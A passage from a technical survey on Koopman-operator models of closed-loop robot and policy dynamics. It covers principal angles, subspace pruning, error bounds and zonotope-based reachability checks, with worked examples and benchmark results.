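where a, which must exceed 1/2, describes how fast the eigenvalues of K decay. The second term is the projection error and shrinks as n grows. The first is the sampling error and grows with n unless m keeps pace. Their robot models therefore add data and dimensions together, round by round. The bound assumes independent samples, and it also assumes that the observables are the leading eigenfunctions of K (an eigenfunction is an observable that the dynamics only multiply by a constant), which is roughly what training is supposed to find. It is better read as a description of the trade-off than as a guarantee for a trained encoder.

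A larger dictionary also makes the initial set harder to describe. If x1 can start anywhere between −2 and 2, the pairs (x1, x1²) form a curved arc. The smallest box around the arc contains (0, 4), which is not the lifted state of any x1. Each additional nonlinear observable makes the set curve in another direction.

Adding observables can give the fitted model dynamics that the loop doesn't have. Adding x2² to the running example's exact dictionary breaks its closure, partly because the next value of x2² contains x1⁴. With x1 and x2 independent and uniform on [−1, 1], the least-squares approximation of x1⁴ is 0.77 x1² − 0.09 x2². The fitted coefficient of x2² on itself is therefore 0.16 instead of 0.25, a decay rate that comes from the dictionary and the sampling.

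If the observables include the state, it is easy to recover, but the dictionary must then express the next value of every state variable, including the policy network's contribution. If the loop has several fixed points, an exact model that includes the state must also contain a combination of observables that stays constant along every trajectory, because the matrix must map several different lifted states to themselves. Bakker and colleagues derive the continuous-time version of this result. For the clipped loop, no continuous dictionary that includes the state gives an exact model.

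### Measuring the angle

Principal angles give the modeller a measure that depends on the subspace, not on which observables span it or how they are scaled. Let S be the set of all linear combinations of the dictionary, and KS the set of their images under K. The inner product of two observables is the average of their product over the data, which gives them lengths and angles like ordinary vectors. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any member of S and any member of KS. The second is the smallest angle between members that are orthogonal to the first pair, and so on. If S is invariant, all the angles are zero.

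Haseli and Cortés (2023), in *Invariance Proximity*, connect the largest angle to prediction error. Their invariance proximity is the worst relative one-step error over all observables in S:

max ‖Kf − (EDMD's prediction of Kf)‖ / ‖Kf‖, over all f in S with Kf ≠ 0.

They prove that it equals the sine of the largest principal angle. It lies between 0 and 1 and does not depend on the choice of basis.

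The running example can be worked by hand, again with x1 and x2 independent and uniform on [−1, 1]. Start with the dictionary (x1, x2). K sends x1 to 0.9 x1, which is in S, so one angle is zero. K sends x2 to 0.5 x2 + x1². The average of x2² is 1/3 and the average of x1⁴ is 0.2, while x1² is orthogonal to both x1 and x2. The squared length of the image is therefore 0.25/3 + 0.2 = 0.2833, of which the dictionary misses 0.2. The unexplained share is √(0.2/0.2833) = 0.84, an angle of about 57 degrees. Other dictionaries give:

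| Dictionary | Invariance proximity | Largest angle |
|---|---|---|
| x1, x2 | 0.84 | 57° |
| 1, x1, x2 | 0.72 | 46° |
| x1, x2, x1² | 0 | 0° |
| x1, x2, x1², x2² | 0.96 | 73° |

The constant helps because it can represent the average of x1². Despite the high value in the last row, the fourth dictionary still contains the exact three-function model, and it predicts x1 and x2 perfectly at every step. Its predictions are wrong only for observables that involve x2². Invariance proximity measures the worst case over everything in S, so a high value doesn't imply a poor prediction for a particular observable. A low value is more informative because it applies to every observable in S.

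Haseli and Cortés report the same effect in a very similar system, with x1' = 0.9 x1 and x2' = 0.4(sin x2 + x1²) + 0.01 x2². For the dictionary (1, x1, x2, x1²), the worst relative error is 4.8 percent. Adding x2² raises it to 82.3 percent. In their system, the larger dictionary also predicted the lifted state as a whole less accurately, with clearly higher and more widely spread errors over 100 simulated trajectories of ten steps.

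### Computing it from transitions

The calculation doesn't require the equations of the system:

1. Put the lifted states ψ(x) into the rows of a matrix Ψ₀ and the lifted successors ψ(y) into the rows of Ψ₁. Each column then holds one observable's values across the data.
2. Compute orthonormal bases Q₀ and Q₁ for the two column spaces.
3. Compute the singular values of Q₀ᵀQ₁. They are the cosines of the principal angles.

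For very small angles, the cosine is so close to 1 that rounding errors dominate. The Python library SciPy has a routine that deals with this.

An equivalent method fits EDMD twice, once forwards and once backwards in time. If S is invariant and the data are varied enough, the two matrices are inverses of each other. Haseli and Cortés's paper on forward–backward consistency shows that, in general, the largest eigenvalue of the identity minus the product of the two matrices is the squared sine of the largest angle. For the dictionary (x1, x2), the forward fit multiplies x2 by 0.5. The backward fit would have to multiply x2 by 2 to undo this, but the least-squares value is only 0.588. The product is 0.294, and 1 − 0.294 = 0.706, so the sine of the largest angle is √0.706 ≈ 0.84.

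Conradie and colleagues prove that the computed angles converge to the true ones as the number of transitions grows, but too few transitions give misleading angles. If there are only as many transitions as observables, both column spaces normally fill the whole space, so every angle is zero. For example, two transitions, starting from (1, 0) and (0, 1), would give the dictionary (x1, x2) a perfect score. The test therefore needs many more transitions than observables.

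The angle also depends on where the data come from. The same dictionary has an angle of 9 degrees when x1 and x2 range over [−0.1, 0.1], and 72 degrees when they range over [−2, 2]. Transitions recorded mostly near an agent's goal can therefore make a dictionary look nearly invariant even when it fails badly elsewhere.

Randomness causes an error in the other direction. *Data-Driven optimal control via Koopman operators and Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equations* (2026) extends invariance proximity to general linear operators, including the expected-value version of K for a random loop. But with only one recorded successor per state, the three steps above count the scatter of the successors as part of the unexplained share, so a dictionary that is exactly invariant on average will not appear invariant.

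### Dropping the observables that fit worst

Each principal angle belongs to a particular combination of dictionary functions, called a principal observable. The combinations with large angles are the ones whose images leave S. Conradie and colleagues use the angles to shrink a model. Their principal angle decomposition (PAD) keeps the r principal observables with the smallest angles and restricts the fitted matrix to them.

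EDMD models are usually shrunk by truncating a singular value decomposition (SVD), which keeps the combinations of observables that vary most in the data. How much an observable varies has little to do with how well the model predicts it, so PAD should do better for the same r. Conradie and colleagues tested this on two systems.

One test system was a lightly damped Duffing oscillator, with 1,000 transitions from 50 trajectories and a dictionary of 100 Chebyshev polynomials (a numerically better-behaved basis for ordinary polynomials). About 60 of the principal observables had small angles. Their one-step errors rose with the angle up to about 0.01 radians and then levelled off, so the researchers kept only the observables below that angle. Over 20-step forecasts of the position, PAD was more accurate than SVD truncation with the same number of observables, mainly in the early steps, and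 the two were about equal by the end.

The other system was the Lorenz equations, a standard chaotic benchmark, with 100 radial basis functions as observables. At short horizons, PAD nearly matched the full model's accuracy with about half of the observables, while SVD truncation needed nearly all of them. PAD's advantage at short horizons is expected because the angles compare S with its image after a single step. Error growth over many steps needs separate bounds.

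PAD works perfectly on the running example's four-function dictionary. Three angles are zero, and the nonzero fourth belongs to the combination x2² − 0.56 x1². Dropping that combination leaves exactly the span of x1, x2 and x1².

One pass of PAD is not always enough. Suppose K sends g₀ to g₁, g₁ to g₂, and g₂ to g₃, where all four functions are mutually orthogonal, and the dictionary is (g₀, g₁, g₂). Two angles are zero and one is 90 degrees, so PAD drops g₀. The remaining pair (g₁, g₂) has the image (g₂, g₃), so one angle is again 90 degrees, and repeating the procedure eventually removes everything. Delay dictionaries have the same structure. Conradie and colleagues note that all the angles for a delay dictionary except the last are zero by construction, so a long list of zeros doesn't show whether the history is long enough.

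Shah and Cortés (2026), in *Subspace Pruning via Principal Vectors for Accurate Koopman-Based Approximations*, therefore recompute the angles after each removal and stop only when the largest is within a chosen tolerance. They compare removing one combination at a time with removing every offending one at once. Both methods preserve exact eigenfunctions in the dictionary, but approximate ones can change slightly in each round. If an approximate eigenfunction of length 1 makes an angle with its image whose sine is at most ε, and every dropped combination has a sine of at least γ, then a round moves it by at most ε/γ. These changes can accumulate over many rounds, and the bound is looser when some of the dropped combinations were only slightly bad. They recommend removing the worst combinations in batches until a loose tolerance is met, then removing one at a time until the strict tolerance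 is met. *Koopman Subspace Pruning in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces via Principal Vectors* (2026) applies the same measure to kernel dictionaries.

Pruning can also remove what the modeller wanted to know. With the dictionary (x1, x2), pruning removes x2 and leaves x1, which is exactly invariant and scores zero but can't be used to answer any question about x2. Shah and Cortés run the linear model on the pruned observables and use an additional map to recover the state from them. The designer decides how much invariance to give up to recover the state more accurately. If the pruned observables no longer carry enough information about the state, the designer has to either loosen the tolerance or start from a richer dictionary.

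## How large can the prediction error be?

Principal angles measure how much of an observable leaves the dictionary's span in one step, on average over the data. A safety argument needs a bound on how far the predicted state can be from the real one, at every relevant state and throughout the horizon. Researchers have proved several error bounds for Koopman models, but most cover only one source of error or only an average over states.

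### Three kinds of error

Conradie and colleagues divide the error of a fitted model into estimation error, projection error and numerical error. Numerical error comes from computer arithmetic and from any later compression of the matrix.

The DMD model that we fitted to three transitions of the running example has both estimation and projection error. Its term 1.8 x1 is estimation error, because it would vanish with unlimited data spread evenly over the square from −1 to 1. The missing x1² term is projection error, which more data cannot remove. The mean squared error over the square is 1.28, with 1.08 from estimation error and 0.2 from projection error.

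Noise in the measured states biases the fitted model, and collecting more data doesn't remove the bias. Suppose the true rule is x2' = 0.5 x2, the values of x2 have variance 1/3, and sensor noise adds another 1/30. Least squares doesn't distinguish noise in its inputs from real variation, so even with unlimited data the fitted coefficient is 0.5/1.1, or about 0.45. Data from a simulator avoid this problem.

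Numerical error is usually small, but a badly scaled dictionary can make it large. With the monomials 1, x, ..., x⁹ and x uniform on [0, 1], solving for A can magnify rounding errors by a factor of about 10¹³, and double precision has only about 16 significant digits. The theorems below assume exact arithmetic.

### How much data does EDMD need?

Nüske, Peitz and colleagues (2021), in *Finite-data error bounds for Koopman-based prediction and control*, bounded the estimation error for systems that follow ordinary or stochastic differential equations. Suppose the dictionary has N observables, and the fitted matrix should be within ε of the ideal one, which unlimited, noise-free data would give, with probability at least 1 − δ. Up to constants, a sufficient number of transitions is

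N² / (δε²).

Each entry of the matrices G and H, divided by the number of transitions m, is an average over the data, so its variance falls as 1/m when the samples are independent. The proof uses Chebyshev's inequality to bound the probability that an entry's error is too large, then adds these bounds over all N² entries. Halving ε takes four times as much data. For 100 observables, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives two billion transitions, ignoring constant factors. Nüske and colleagues call the bound rather coarse.

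The theorem allows two ways of collecting data. One is to draw states independently from a fixed distribution, such as the uniform distribution over a bounded region that trajectories never leave. A modeller with a simulator can do this by resetting the environment to random states. States in an agent's ordinary logs aren't independent, because each one follows from the one before.

The data can instead come from one long trajectory whose states follow a distribution that the dynamics leave unchanged. The theorem then also requires K to shrink every observable with zero average exponentially fast. Deterministic loops can't meet this condition, because x and F(x) have the same distribution, so the average of g(F(x))² equals the average of g(x)² and K preserves the size of every observable. This version therefore needs randomness in the policy or the environment. *Variance representations and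 convergence rates for data-driven approximations of Koopman operators* (2024) proves bounds under weaker conditions and finds that many deterministic systems converge faster than random ones. A long trajectory is still of little use if the agent reaches its goal and stays there.

Nüske and colleagues also bound the error of predicted trajectories, but they compare the fitted linear model with the ideal linear model for the same dictionary, and neither has to be close to the real loop. Other researchers have also bounded the projection error, using finite elements, which are simple functions defined on the small cells of a mesh. According to Strässer and colleagues, all the bounds on the full error of ordinary EDMD are L2 bounds, which limit the mean squared error.

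### Why an average is not enough

If the root-mean-square error over a region is 0.01, the error could still be 1 on one ten-thousandth of the region's volume. If the region is a ten-dimensional cube, a smaller cube with that share of its volume has sides about 40 percent as long, and all the starting states that lead to a collision could lie inside it. The agent may also enter this smaller cube often, since a policy can steer every trajectory through the same narrow part of the state space.

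Bounding the error at every state requires a limit on how quickly the error can change between states. If its slope is at most L, a large error at one state implies large errors nearby, which raise the average. On an interval of length 10 with L = 1, a root-mean-square error of 0.01 limits the largest error to about 0.14. The bound is much weaker in high dimensions. With d state variables, it scales as the root-mean-square error to the power 2/(d + 2), so with ten variables, halving the bound requires a root-mean-square error 64 times smaller.

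### Uniform bounds for kernel EDMD

*L∞-error bounds for approximations of the Koopman operator* (Köhne, Philipp and colleagues, 2024) gave the first bounds on the error of kernel EDMD at every state. These bounds cover estimation and projection error together and hold with certainty rather than with high probability.

The proof begins by showing that kernel EDMD interpolates. For an observable g in the kernel's function space, the fitted version of Kg equals the true Kg at every recorded state, so the two can differ only at other states. Interpolation theory bounds this difference if Kg also belongs to the kernel's function space. Köhne and colleagues prove that it does for Wendland kernels, which are bumps that are zero beyond a fixed distance, as long as F is smooth enough. For the widely used Gaussian kernel, this can hold only if F is affine, meaning linear plus a constant.

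The size of the gaps between recorded states determines the bound. The fill distance h is the largest distance from any state in the region to the nearest recorded state. For a square grid with spacing 0.1, it is half the diagonal of a cell, or about 0.07. In the form that Mezić and colleagues give, the error at every state is at most

C₁ h^(k + 1/2) + C₂ h'^(k + 1/2)

times the size of the observable in the kernel's norm. Here h' is the fill distance of the successors, and k is a whole number that describes the kernel's smoothness. If F has slope at most L, h' is at most Lh, so good coverage of the starting states also gives good coverage of the successors.

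With k = 1, halving this bound takes about 2.5 times as many well-spread transitions for two state variables and about 100 times as many for ten. A smoother kernel makes the bound shrink faster as transitions are added, but F must then be smoother too. Mezić and colleagues require F to have m bounded, continuous derivatives, with m greater than (d + 1)/2 + k. For k = 1, F needs three derivatives with two state variables and seven with ten.

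*Improved error bounds for Koopman operator and reconstructed trajectories approximations* (Olguín, Osses and Ramírez, 2025) proves a probabilistic error bound for kernel EDMD that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of samples, and extends it to average predicted trajectories. *Koopman for stochastic dynamics* (Hertel, Philipp and colleagues, 2025) proves uniform bounds on the error in the expected value for loops with randomness.

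### What a ReLU or clipped policy breaks

Many policy networks consist of ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a policy is continuous but has kinks, like a clipped policy. The finite-data bounds of Nüske and colleagues allow kinks because they only require F to have a limited slope, but kinks violate the smoothness condition for the uniform bounds.

If g is a state variable that the action affects, Kg is the next value of that variable, so it has the policy's kinks. A function with a kink has fewer than 3/2 derivatives in the fractional sense that defines Sobolev spaces. The function space of a Wendland kernel requires (d + 1)/2 + k derivatives, which is at least 3/2 when there are two or more state variables. Kg then lies outside the space, and the theorem gives no rate for it.

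A network with tanh units is smooth, so it can satisfy the condition, but the constants may be very large because they depend on the derivatives of F. For example, the third derivative of tanh(10x) is −2,000 at zero. A smooth network also doesn't help if the environment clips the network's actions. If the policy picks from a short list of discrete actions, F can jump, and then even its slope is unbounded.

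Randomness doesn't necessarily remove the kinks. If zero-mean noise is added to the next state after the policy has chosen its action, the expected next state is the same kinked function as before. But noise that acts continuously in time can make K smoother, as Mezić and colleagues point out.

A modeller can still bound the error for a loop with kinks if the error's slope is at most L. The error at any state is then at most the largest recorded error plus Lh, where h is the largest distance from any state to the nearest sample. For example, a modeller might compare the clipped loop on x1 = 0 with the DMD model x2' = 0.908 x2 at samples every 0.1 from x2 = −5 to 5. The largest recorded error is 0.571, at x2 = ±1.4. The error's slope is at most 0.408 and h is 0.05, so the error is at most 0.592 throughout the interval. The true maximum is 0.583, at the kinks.

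Here we know the slope from the equations. Multiplying the norms of a network's weight matrices gives a valid upper limit on its slope, but for deep networks that limit is often far too large to be useful. The number of samples needed to make h small also grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

### How one-step errors build up

Suppose the one-step remainder ψ(F(x)) − Aψ(x) has length at most e for every state x in some region. Let r be the norm of A, the largest factor by which A can lengthen a vector. Let Eₜ be the distance between the model's lifted state and the real one after t steps.

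In the next step, the matrix stretches the existing error by at most r, and the new remainder adds at most e:

Eₜ₊₁ ≤ r Eₜ + e.

Both start from the same lifted state, so E₀ = 0. Applying the inequality T times gives

E_T ≤ e(1 + r + r² + ... + r^(T−1)) = e(r^T − 1)/(r − 1),

or eT if r = 1. For e = 0.001 the bounds are:

| Norm r | 20 steps | 200 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.013 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
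| 1.00 | 0.020 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 1.01 | 0.022 | 0.63 | 14 |
| 1.05 | 0.033 | 346 | about 790 million |

When r is below 1, old errors fade and the bound never exceeds e/(1 − r). When r is above 1, the bound grows exponentially, and reducing e helps little. At r = 1.05, cutting the one-step error e to a tenth keeps the bound below a given level for at most 47 more steps.

The formula can be very pessimistic, because it assumes the worst possible stretching at every step. The exact matrix of the running example has eigenvalues 0.9, 0.81 and 0.5, and every trajectory settles at the origin. Its norm is nevertheless 1.35, because a large x1² feeds into x2 before it decays. If a fitted model had this matrix and a one-step error of up to 0.001, the formula would give about 10²³ after 200 steps. A better bound uses the norms of the powers of A:

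E_T ≤ e(1 + ‖A‖ + ‖A²‖ + ... + ‖A^(T−1)‖).

For this matrix the sum stays below 14 however large T is, so the error never exceeds 0.014.

Both bounds hold only if the real trajectory stays in the region where e is valid. In the clipped version of the running example, where actions must lie between −1 and 1, the three-observable model is exact while x2 is between −10/7 and 10/7, so e = 0 there. The state (2, 1) is in this region, but the first step takes x2 to 4.5, where the policy's action of −3.15 is clipped to −1. The real x2 then goes to 7.64 and 10.79 and keeps growing, while the model predicts 5.49, 5.37 and a return to zero. Using e = 0 in the formula would wrongly give zero error for all time.

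A verifier can rule this out by checking the region step by step. If the real trajectory has stayed in the region through step t, the error bound holds at step t + 1. The verifier then checks that every state within that bound of the model's prediction is in the region. If so, the real state at step t + 1 is too, and the verifier can move on to the next step. In the example, this check fails at the first step.

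### Multi-step bounds from the fitted model

The accumulation formula uses the same worst-case e at every step and for every observable. Conradie and colleagues derive bounds for the specific observable the user wants to predict. They compute these bounds after the fit, from the same transitions.

Let S be the dictionary's span and P the projection onto it. With unlimited data, EDMD predicts an observable g after n steps as (PK)ⁿg. At each step, part of the observable leaves S and the model drops it. The total error is the sum of these dropped parts, each carried forward through the remaining steps, so

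‖Kⁿg − (PK)ⁿg‖ ≤ Σ ‖(PK)ʲ‖ × ‖the part of Kⁿ⁻ʲg outside S‖,

where j runs from 0 to n − 1. They also prove a bound that replaces ‖(PK)ʲ‖ by ‖PK‖ʲ, squares the terms, adds them and takes the square root. They recommend this root-of-squares bound when the norm of K is close to 1.

Neither bound can be calculated directly, because Kⁿ⁻ʲg is unknown. Conradie and colleagues replace it by the model's own prediction for one step less, followed by one true step. This needs one more matrix, L, the sum of ψ(y)ψ(y)ᵀ over the recorded successors. For an observable cᵀψ, the mean squared one-step error over M transitions is

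cᵀ(L − AGAᵀ)c / M.

The computed error bound is exact for one step, apart from sampling error. For more steps it is a first-order approximation and can be smaller than the real error, so it is not a guaranteed bound.

Suppose the running example uses the dictionary (x1, x2), with starting points spread evenly over the square from −1 to 1, and the model predicts x2 two steps ahead. The model gives 0.25 x2, the true value is 0.25 x2 + 1.31 x1², and the root-mean-square error is 0.586. The computed sum is 0.626 and the root-of-squares formula gives 0.460. The published algorithm takes the smaller of the two, which is below the actual error. The formula underestimates the error because it ignores what happens to x1² after it leaves the dictionary's span, when 81 percent of it remains one step later in the true loop.

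### A bound for one starting state

These averages have the same weakness as any L2 bound, so Conradie and colleagues also derive a pointwise version for kernels. An observable's value at a state x is its inner product with the kernel function centred at x. One step of the dynamics moves that function's centre from x to F(x). To predict from a new start x₀, the method approximates the kernel function centred at x₀ by a combination of the kernel functions centred at the recorded states, then moves each centre in the combination forward one step.

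The error at step n is then at most the norm of g times the sum of an initialisation error and a projection error. The initialisation error is zero if x₀ is a recorded state and grows as x₀ gets further from the data. The projection error has the same form as before. The method needs no assumption about how the data were sampled, but the numerical version still uses the first-order approximation.

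Each calculation covers one initial state x₀, so a claim about a set of initial states needs a further argument. The bound also requires K to be a bounded operator on the kernel's space, which may not be true if the policy has kinks. The computation would not detect this problem, because it estimates the norm from a finite matrix, whose norm is always finite.

### Estimating the typical error

Worst-case inequalities assume that every error grows as fast as possible and that all errors point in the same direction. In a space with many dimensions, the sum of 100 errors of equal size and random direction is typically about 10 times as long as one of them, not 100 times. Conradie and colleagues estimate an expected error instead. They draw random functions from a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions, and measure how much the fitted model stretches them on average.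 They then give the errors from different steps random directions and average the length of their sum.

The result is an estimate, and the real error can exceed it. The estimate assumes that the relevant functions behave like draws from the chosen Gaussian process, and Conradie and colleagues say that in general they do not.

They tested the bounds and the estimates on four systems, none of which has a policy in the loop:

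| System | Type of error | Computed bound | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz equations | Average | Almost equal to the true error | Same as the bound |
| Duffing oscillator | Average | Sometimes below the true error | Closer than the bound |
| Lorenz and Duffing | Kernel norm | Looser than for averages | Much closer than the bound |
| Cavity flow | Average | Over 10 times too large | Close throughout |
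| Pluto and its moons | Kernel norm | About 10 times too large | Close throughout |

The result for the Lorenz equations is good because K preserves the average size of every observable on the attractor, so errors neither grow nor shrink on average. An agent that brings many starting states to one goal does not have this property.

The cavity-flow data came from a simulated fluid with 144,000 variables. The true error stayed within three standard deviations of the expected error for most but not all of the forecast. For Pluto and its five moons, the model learned from 80 years of daily positions and velocities and then predicted 72 unseen ten-day steps. The expected error followed the true error closely in the kernel norm but less closely for individual positions and velocities, which matter more when checking for a collision.

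Modellers can also use the bounds to choose a dictionary. In another test on the Pluto data, Conradie and colleagues adjusted two parameters of 200 radial basis functions to minimise the computed bounds on ten years of data. Prediction errors on the following ten years also fell. After such tuning, a modeller should check the bound on transitions that were not used in the tuning, because the optimiser may have found parameters that make the computed bound too small.

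### Which constants come from data?

Every bound contains quantities that the modeller has to assume or obtain in some other way.

| Bound | Computable from the data | Must be assumed or derived separately |
|---|---|---|
| Nüske and colleagues | Number of observables and transitions | Sampling conditions, variances of the matrix entries, norms of the ideal matrices |
| Köhne and colleagues | Fill distance, for a given region | Smoothness of F, the constants C₁ and C₂, the observable's kernel norm |
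| Slope limit | Fill distance, largest recorded error | Slope of the error |
| Accumulation formula | Norm of A and its powers | The one-step bound e |
| Conradie and colleagues, average | All terms of the first-order formula | That the data represent the distribution of interest and the neglected terms are small |
| Conradie and colleagues, pointwise | Initialisation error, first-order projection error | That K is bounded and the neglected terms are small; often the observable's kernel norm |
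| Expected error | The averages over random functions | That the Gaussian process describes the real errors |

Some constants in the uniform bounds are known only to exist. For systems with inputs, the bound in *Two-component controller design to safeguard data-driven predictive control* (2025) holds once the fill distance is below some threshold h₀, but the theorem gives no value for h₀ or for the bound's constant factor. A modeller can therefore use the bound to see how fast the error falls as data accumulate, but not to check whether the current model is accurate enough.

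For a safety check, e is usually the hardest constant to obtain. Testing the model on more states gives only a lower limit on e, because the worst state may not be among them. Conformal methods use such tests to bound the error with a chosen probability. A bound that holds for every state also requires knowing how F behaves between the samples, for example how steep it can be. For a neural-network policy, a limit on the slope can be computed from the weights, which the modeller usually has. For the environment, the limit has to come from the environment's equations or from an assumption.

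## How is a safety property checked on a Koopman model?

A typical safety question is whether the closed loop can enter an unsafe region, such as the far side of a wall, from any state in a given initial set. The reachable set at a given step consists of every state the loop can be in at that step, so the loop is safe if no reachable set overlaps the unsafe region. Verification tools can rarely compute these sets exactly, so they compute over-approximations, which contain every reachable state and possibly others. If no over-approximation overlaps the unsafe region, the loop is safe. An overlap is inconclusive, because it may contain only states the loop never reaches.

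### Why linear systems are easy to check

A nonlinear map bends a box of states into a curved shape. A tool that works on the nonlinear equations has to enclose this shape in a simpler one after each step. In what engineers call the wrapping effect, each enclosure adds states that the system cannot reach, and the next step carries them forward.

A careless choice of shape causes the same problem in a linear system. Suppose the system rotates an upright square by 45 degrees at every step. The smallest upright box around the rotated square is √2 times as wide as the original. If we draw such a box after every step and rotate that box in the next one, the box after 20 steps is 1,024 times as wide as the original square, although the real set has only rotated.

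Zonotopes avoid this. A zonotope has a centre c and a list of vectors g₁, ..., gₚ, its generators, and it consists of all points

c + a₁g₁ + ... + aₚgₚ, with every coefficient aᵢ between −1 and 1.

A box is a zonotope with one generator along each axis. A matrix A maps a zonotope with centre c and generators gᵢ exactly to the zonotope with centre Ac and generators Agᵢ, so a square stays a square when rotated.

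Testing a zonotope is also cheap. Suppose the unsafe region is everything with q·z ≥ d, which is the space on one side of a flat boundary. The largest value of q·z in the zonotope is

q·c + |q·g₁| + ... + |q·gₚ|,

and if this is below d, the two sets do not meet. For an unsafe region with several flat sides, the test is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

The computation required grows slowly with dimension. A box in 131 dimensions has about 10³⁹ corners, but it can be represented as a zonotope with 132 vectors. Bak, Bogomolov and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems after Koopman Operator Linearization*, note that existing methods for linear systems are efficient even with thousands of variables.

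### Checking the running example

A Koopman model has linear dynamics, but lifting makes the initial set curved. Suppose the running example starts with x1 between 0.9 and 1.1 and x2 between −0.1 and 0.1. In the lifted space, this rectangle becomes a curved sheet because the third entry of z must equal the square of the first. Standard tools for linear systems require flat-sided initial sets. Bak and colleagues developed the first reachability algorithms for linear dynamics with a curved initial set.

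The simplest procedure has four steps. Here we use it to check that x2 stays below 2.

1. Lift the initial set. Its states become the points (x1, x2, x1²).
2. Enclose the lifted set. Since x1² lies between 0.81 and 1.21, a box with centre (1, 0, 1.01) and half-widths 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 contains it.
3. Propagate the box with powers of A. After two steps the centre is (0.81, 1.3231, 0.6627), and the generators are (0.081, 0, 0), (0, 0.025, 0) and (0, 0.262, 0.1312).
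4. Test each set against the unsafe region. After two steps x2 is at most 1.3231 + 0.025 + 0.262 = 1.6101, which is below 2.

The second row of A² gives the same result directly. After two steps, x2 equals 0.25 times its starting value plus 1.31 times the starting value of x1², so it lies between about 1.04 and 1.61. The other steps work in the same way:

| Step | Lowest x2 | Highest x2 |
|---|---|---|
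| 0 | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 1.04 | 1.61 |
| 3 | 1.05 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 1.44 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 1.24 |

From step 2 on, x1² is at most 0.794. If x2 is at most 1.6101, its next value, 0.5 x2 + x1², is at most 0.805 + 0.794 = 1.599. So x2 never rises above 1.6101, and the property holds at every step.

We made an enclosure only once, at step 0. Every later row comes from multiplying the same zonotope by a power of A, which adds no further excess. Drawing a new box at every step would give the same bounds on x2 in this simple loop, but looser bounds when the dynamics rotate or mix the variables, as most robots' dynamics do.

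### When the box is too large

The bounds on x2 are exact because x2 depends only on the starting values of x2 and x1², which vary independently. Properties that also involve x1 are harder to check. Suppose the unsafe region is x2 ≥ 2 x1. At step 2, the largest possible value of x2 − 2 x1 in the real loop is −0.172, so the loop is safe then. But the box contains the point (0.9, 0.1, 1.21), which isn't the lift of any real state, since 0.9² is 0.81, not 1.21. From that point, x2 − 2 x1 reaches 0.152 after two steps, so the test fails.

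Bak and colleagues offer several ways to deal with such false alarms. The most direct is to give the whole problem to a solver. For each step k, the solver looks for a starting state x₀ in the initial set such that

z₀ = ψ(x₀),  zₖ = Aᵏz₀,  xₖ = Czₖ,  and xₖ is unsafe.

The model is safe at step k if no initial state x₀ leads to an unsafe state at that step. When the initial and unsafe sets have flat sides, the only nonlinear constraint is z₀ = ψ(x₀). For polynomial observables, a known algorithm always finds the answer, but its running time can be doubly exponential in the number of variables. If the observables include sines and cosines, the problem may be undecidable. Bak and colleagues use dReal, which solves the constraints to within a small numerical tolerance, and they treat borderline cases as potentially unsafe.

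Because this direct encoding is slow, the method first runs the quick test on the box and calls the solver only at steps where the box touches the unsafe region. Two refinements further reduce the number of solver calls.

Hyperplane backpropagation moves the unsafe boundary back to the starting time. In the example, the condition x2 ≥ 2 x1 at step 2 is a condition on the initial lifted state:

1.31 z₃ + 0.25 z₂ ≥ 1.62 z₁.

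In the box, z₃ is at most 1.21 and z₂ is at most 0.1, so only initial states with x1 below 0.994 can satisfy the condition. The algorithm discards the rest of the initial set and lifts what remains. x1² is now at most 0.988, so the condition requires x1 to be below 0.815. No state in the initial set has an x1 that small, so the algorithm has proved safety at step 2 without calling the solver.

Domain splitting cuts the widest range of starting values in half and checks each half separately. There is less curvature over a smaller range, so the boxes fit better. If we split x1 at 1.0, the upper limits on x2 − 2 x1 at step 2 become −0.123 and −0.010. Both are negative, so one split is enough. The published algorithm combines the two refinements by running backpropagation on each piece. It goes back to dReal if it reaches a preset number of splits without an answer.

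How much the refinements help depends on whether the system is safe. On one benchmark, a pair of coupled Van der Pol oscillators, allowing up to five levels of splitting reduced the time to check a safe instance from 191 to 117 seconds but increased the time for an unsafe instance from 38 to 74 seconds, since splitting cannot prove an unsafe system safe.

### Keeping the curve

Boxes fit badly because they ignore the relation between x1 and x1². Polynomial zonotopes preserve it by allowing products and powers of the coefficients. If we write the starting state as x1 = 1 + 0.1a and x2 = 0.1b, with a and b between −1 and 1, the lifted initial set is

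(1, 0, 1) + a (0.1, 0, 0.2) + b (0, 0.1, 0) + a² (0, 0, 0.01).

This is exactly the curved sheet. A matrix can still propagate it without error, by multiplying each of the four vectors. After two steps,

x2 − 2 x1 = −0.31 + 0.1a + 0.025b + 0.0131a².

The largest value is −0.172, the true maximum, and we needed neither a split nor a solver.

Bak and several of his co-authors adopted this representation in 2022, and *Reachability of Koopman linearized systems using explicit kernel approximation* (Bak, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2025) is the extended journal version. Their observables are random Fourier features, which are cosines, so the lifted set isn't exactly polynomial. Taylor model arithmetic handles this by replacing each cosine with a polynomial plus an interval that contains the remainder.

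Checking whether a polynomial zonotope intersects an unsafe region takes a lot of computation, so the algorithm first encloses it in an ordinary zonotope. If the ordinary zonotope does not intersect the region, that step is safe. Otherwise, the algorithm finds the coefficients that give the worst violation, takes the corresponding starting state and runs the linear model from it. If that run enters the unsafe region, the model is unsafe and the run is a counterexample. If not, the algorithm splits the polynomial zonotope and repeats the test on both parts. When splitting no longer helps, it raises the degree of the Taylor polynomials and starts again.

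The journal version adds Gaussian quadrature features, which approximate a kernel using chosen frequencies instead of random ones. It also reweights the features according to the data, so it needs two to three times fewer features for similar accuracy.

### How fast are the checks?

Bak and colleagues tested the 2021 algorithms on four standard nonlinear systems with three to seven state variables. The dictionaries contained 70 to 131 observables made from polynomials in the state and sines and cosines of time. For each system, they moved the boundary of the unsafe region in small steps to produce both safe and unsafe instances. They compared their methods with Flow\*, an established tool that works on the nonlinear differential equations.

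The table gives run times in seconds for some of these instances. The last column gives the times for the polynomial-zonotope method with the same type of observables.

| System | Result | Flow\* | Direct encoding | Domain splitting | Polynomial zonotopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol | Safe | 251 | 788 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| Van der Pol | Unsafe | 498 | 681 | 54 | 0.79 |
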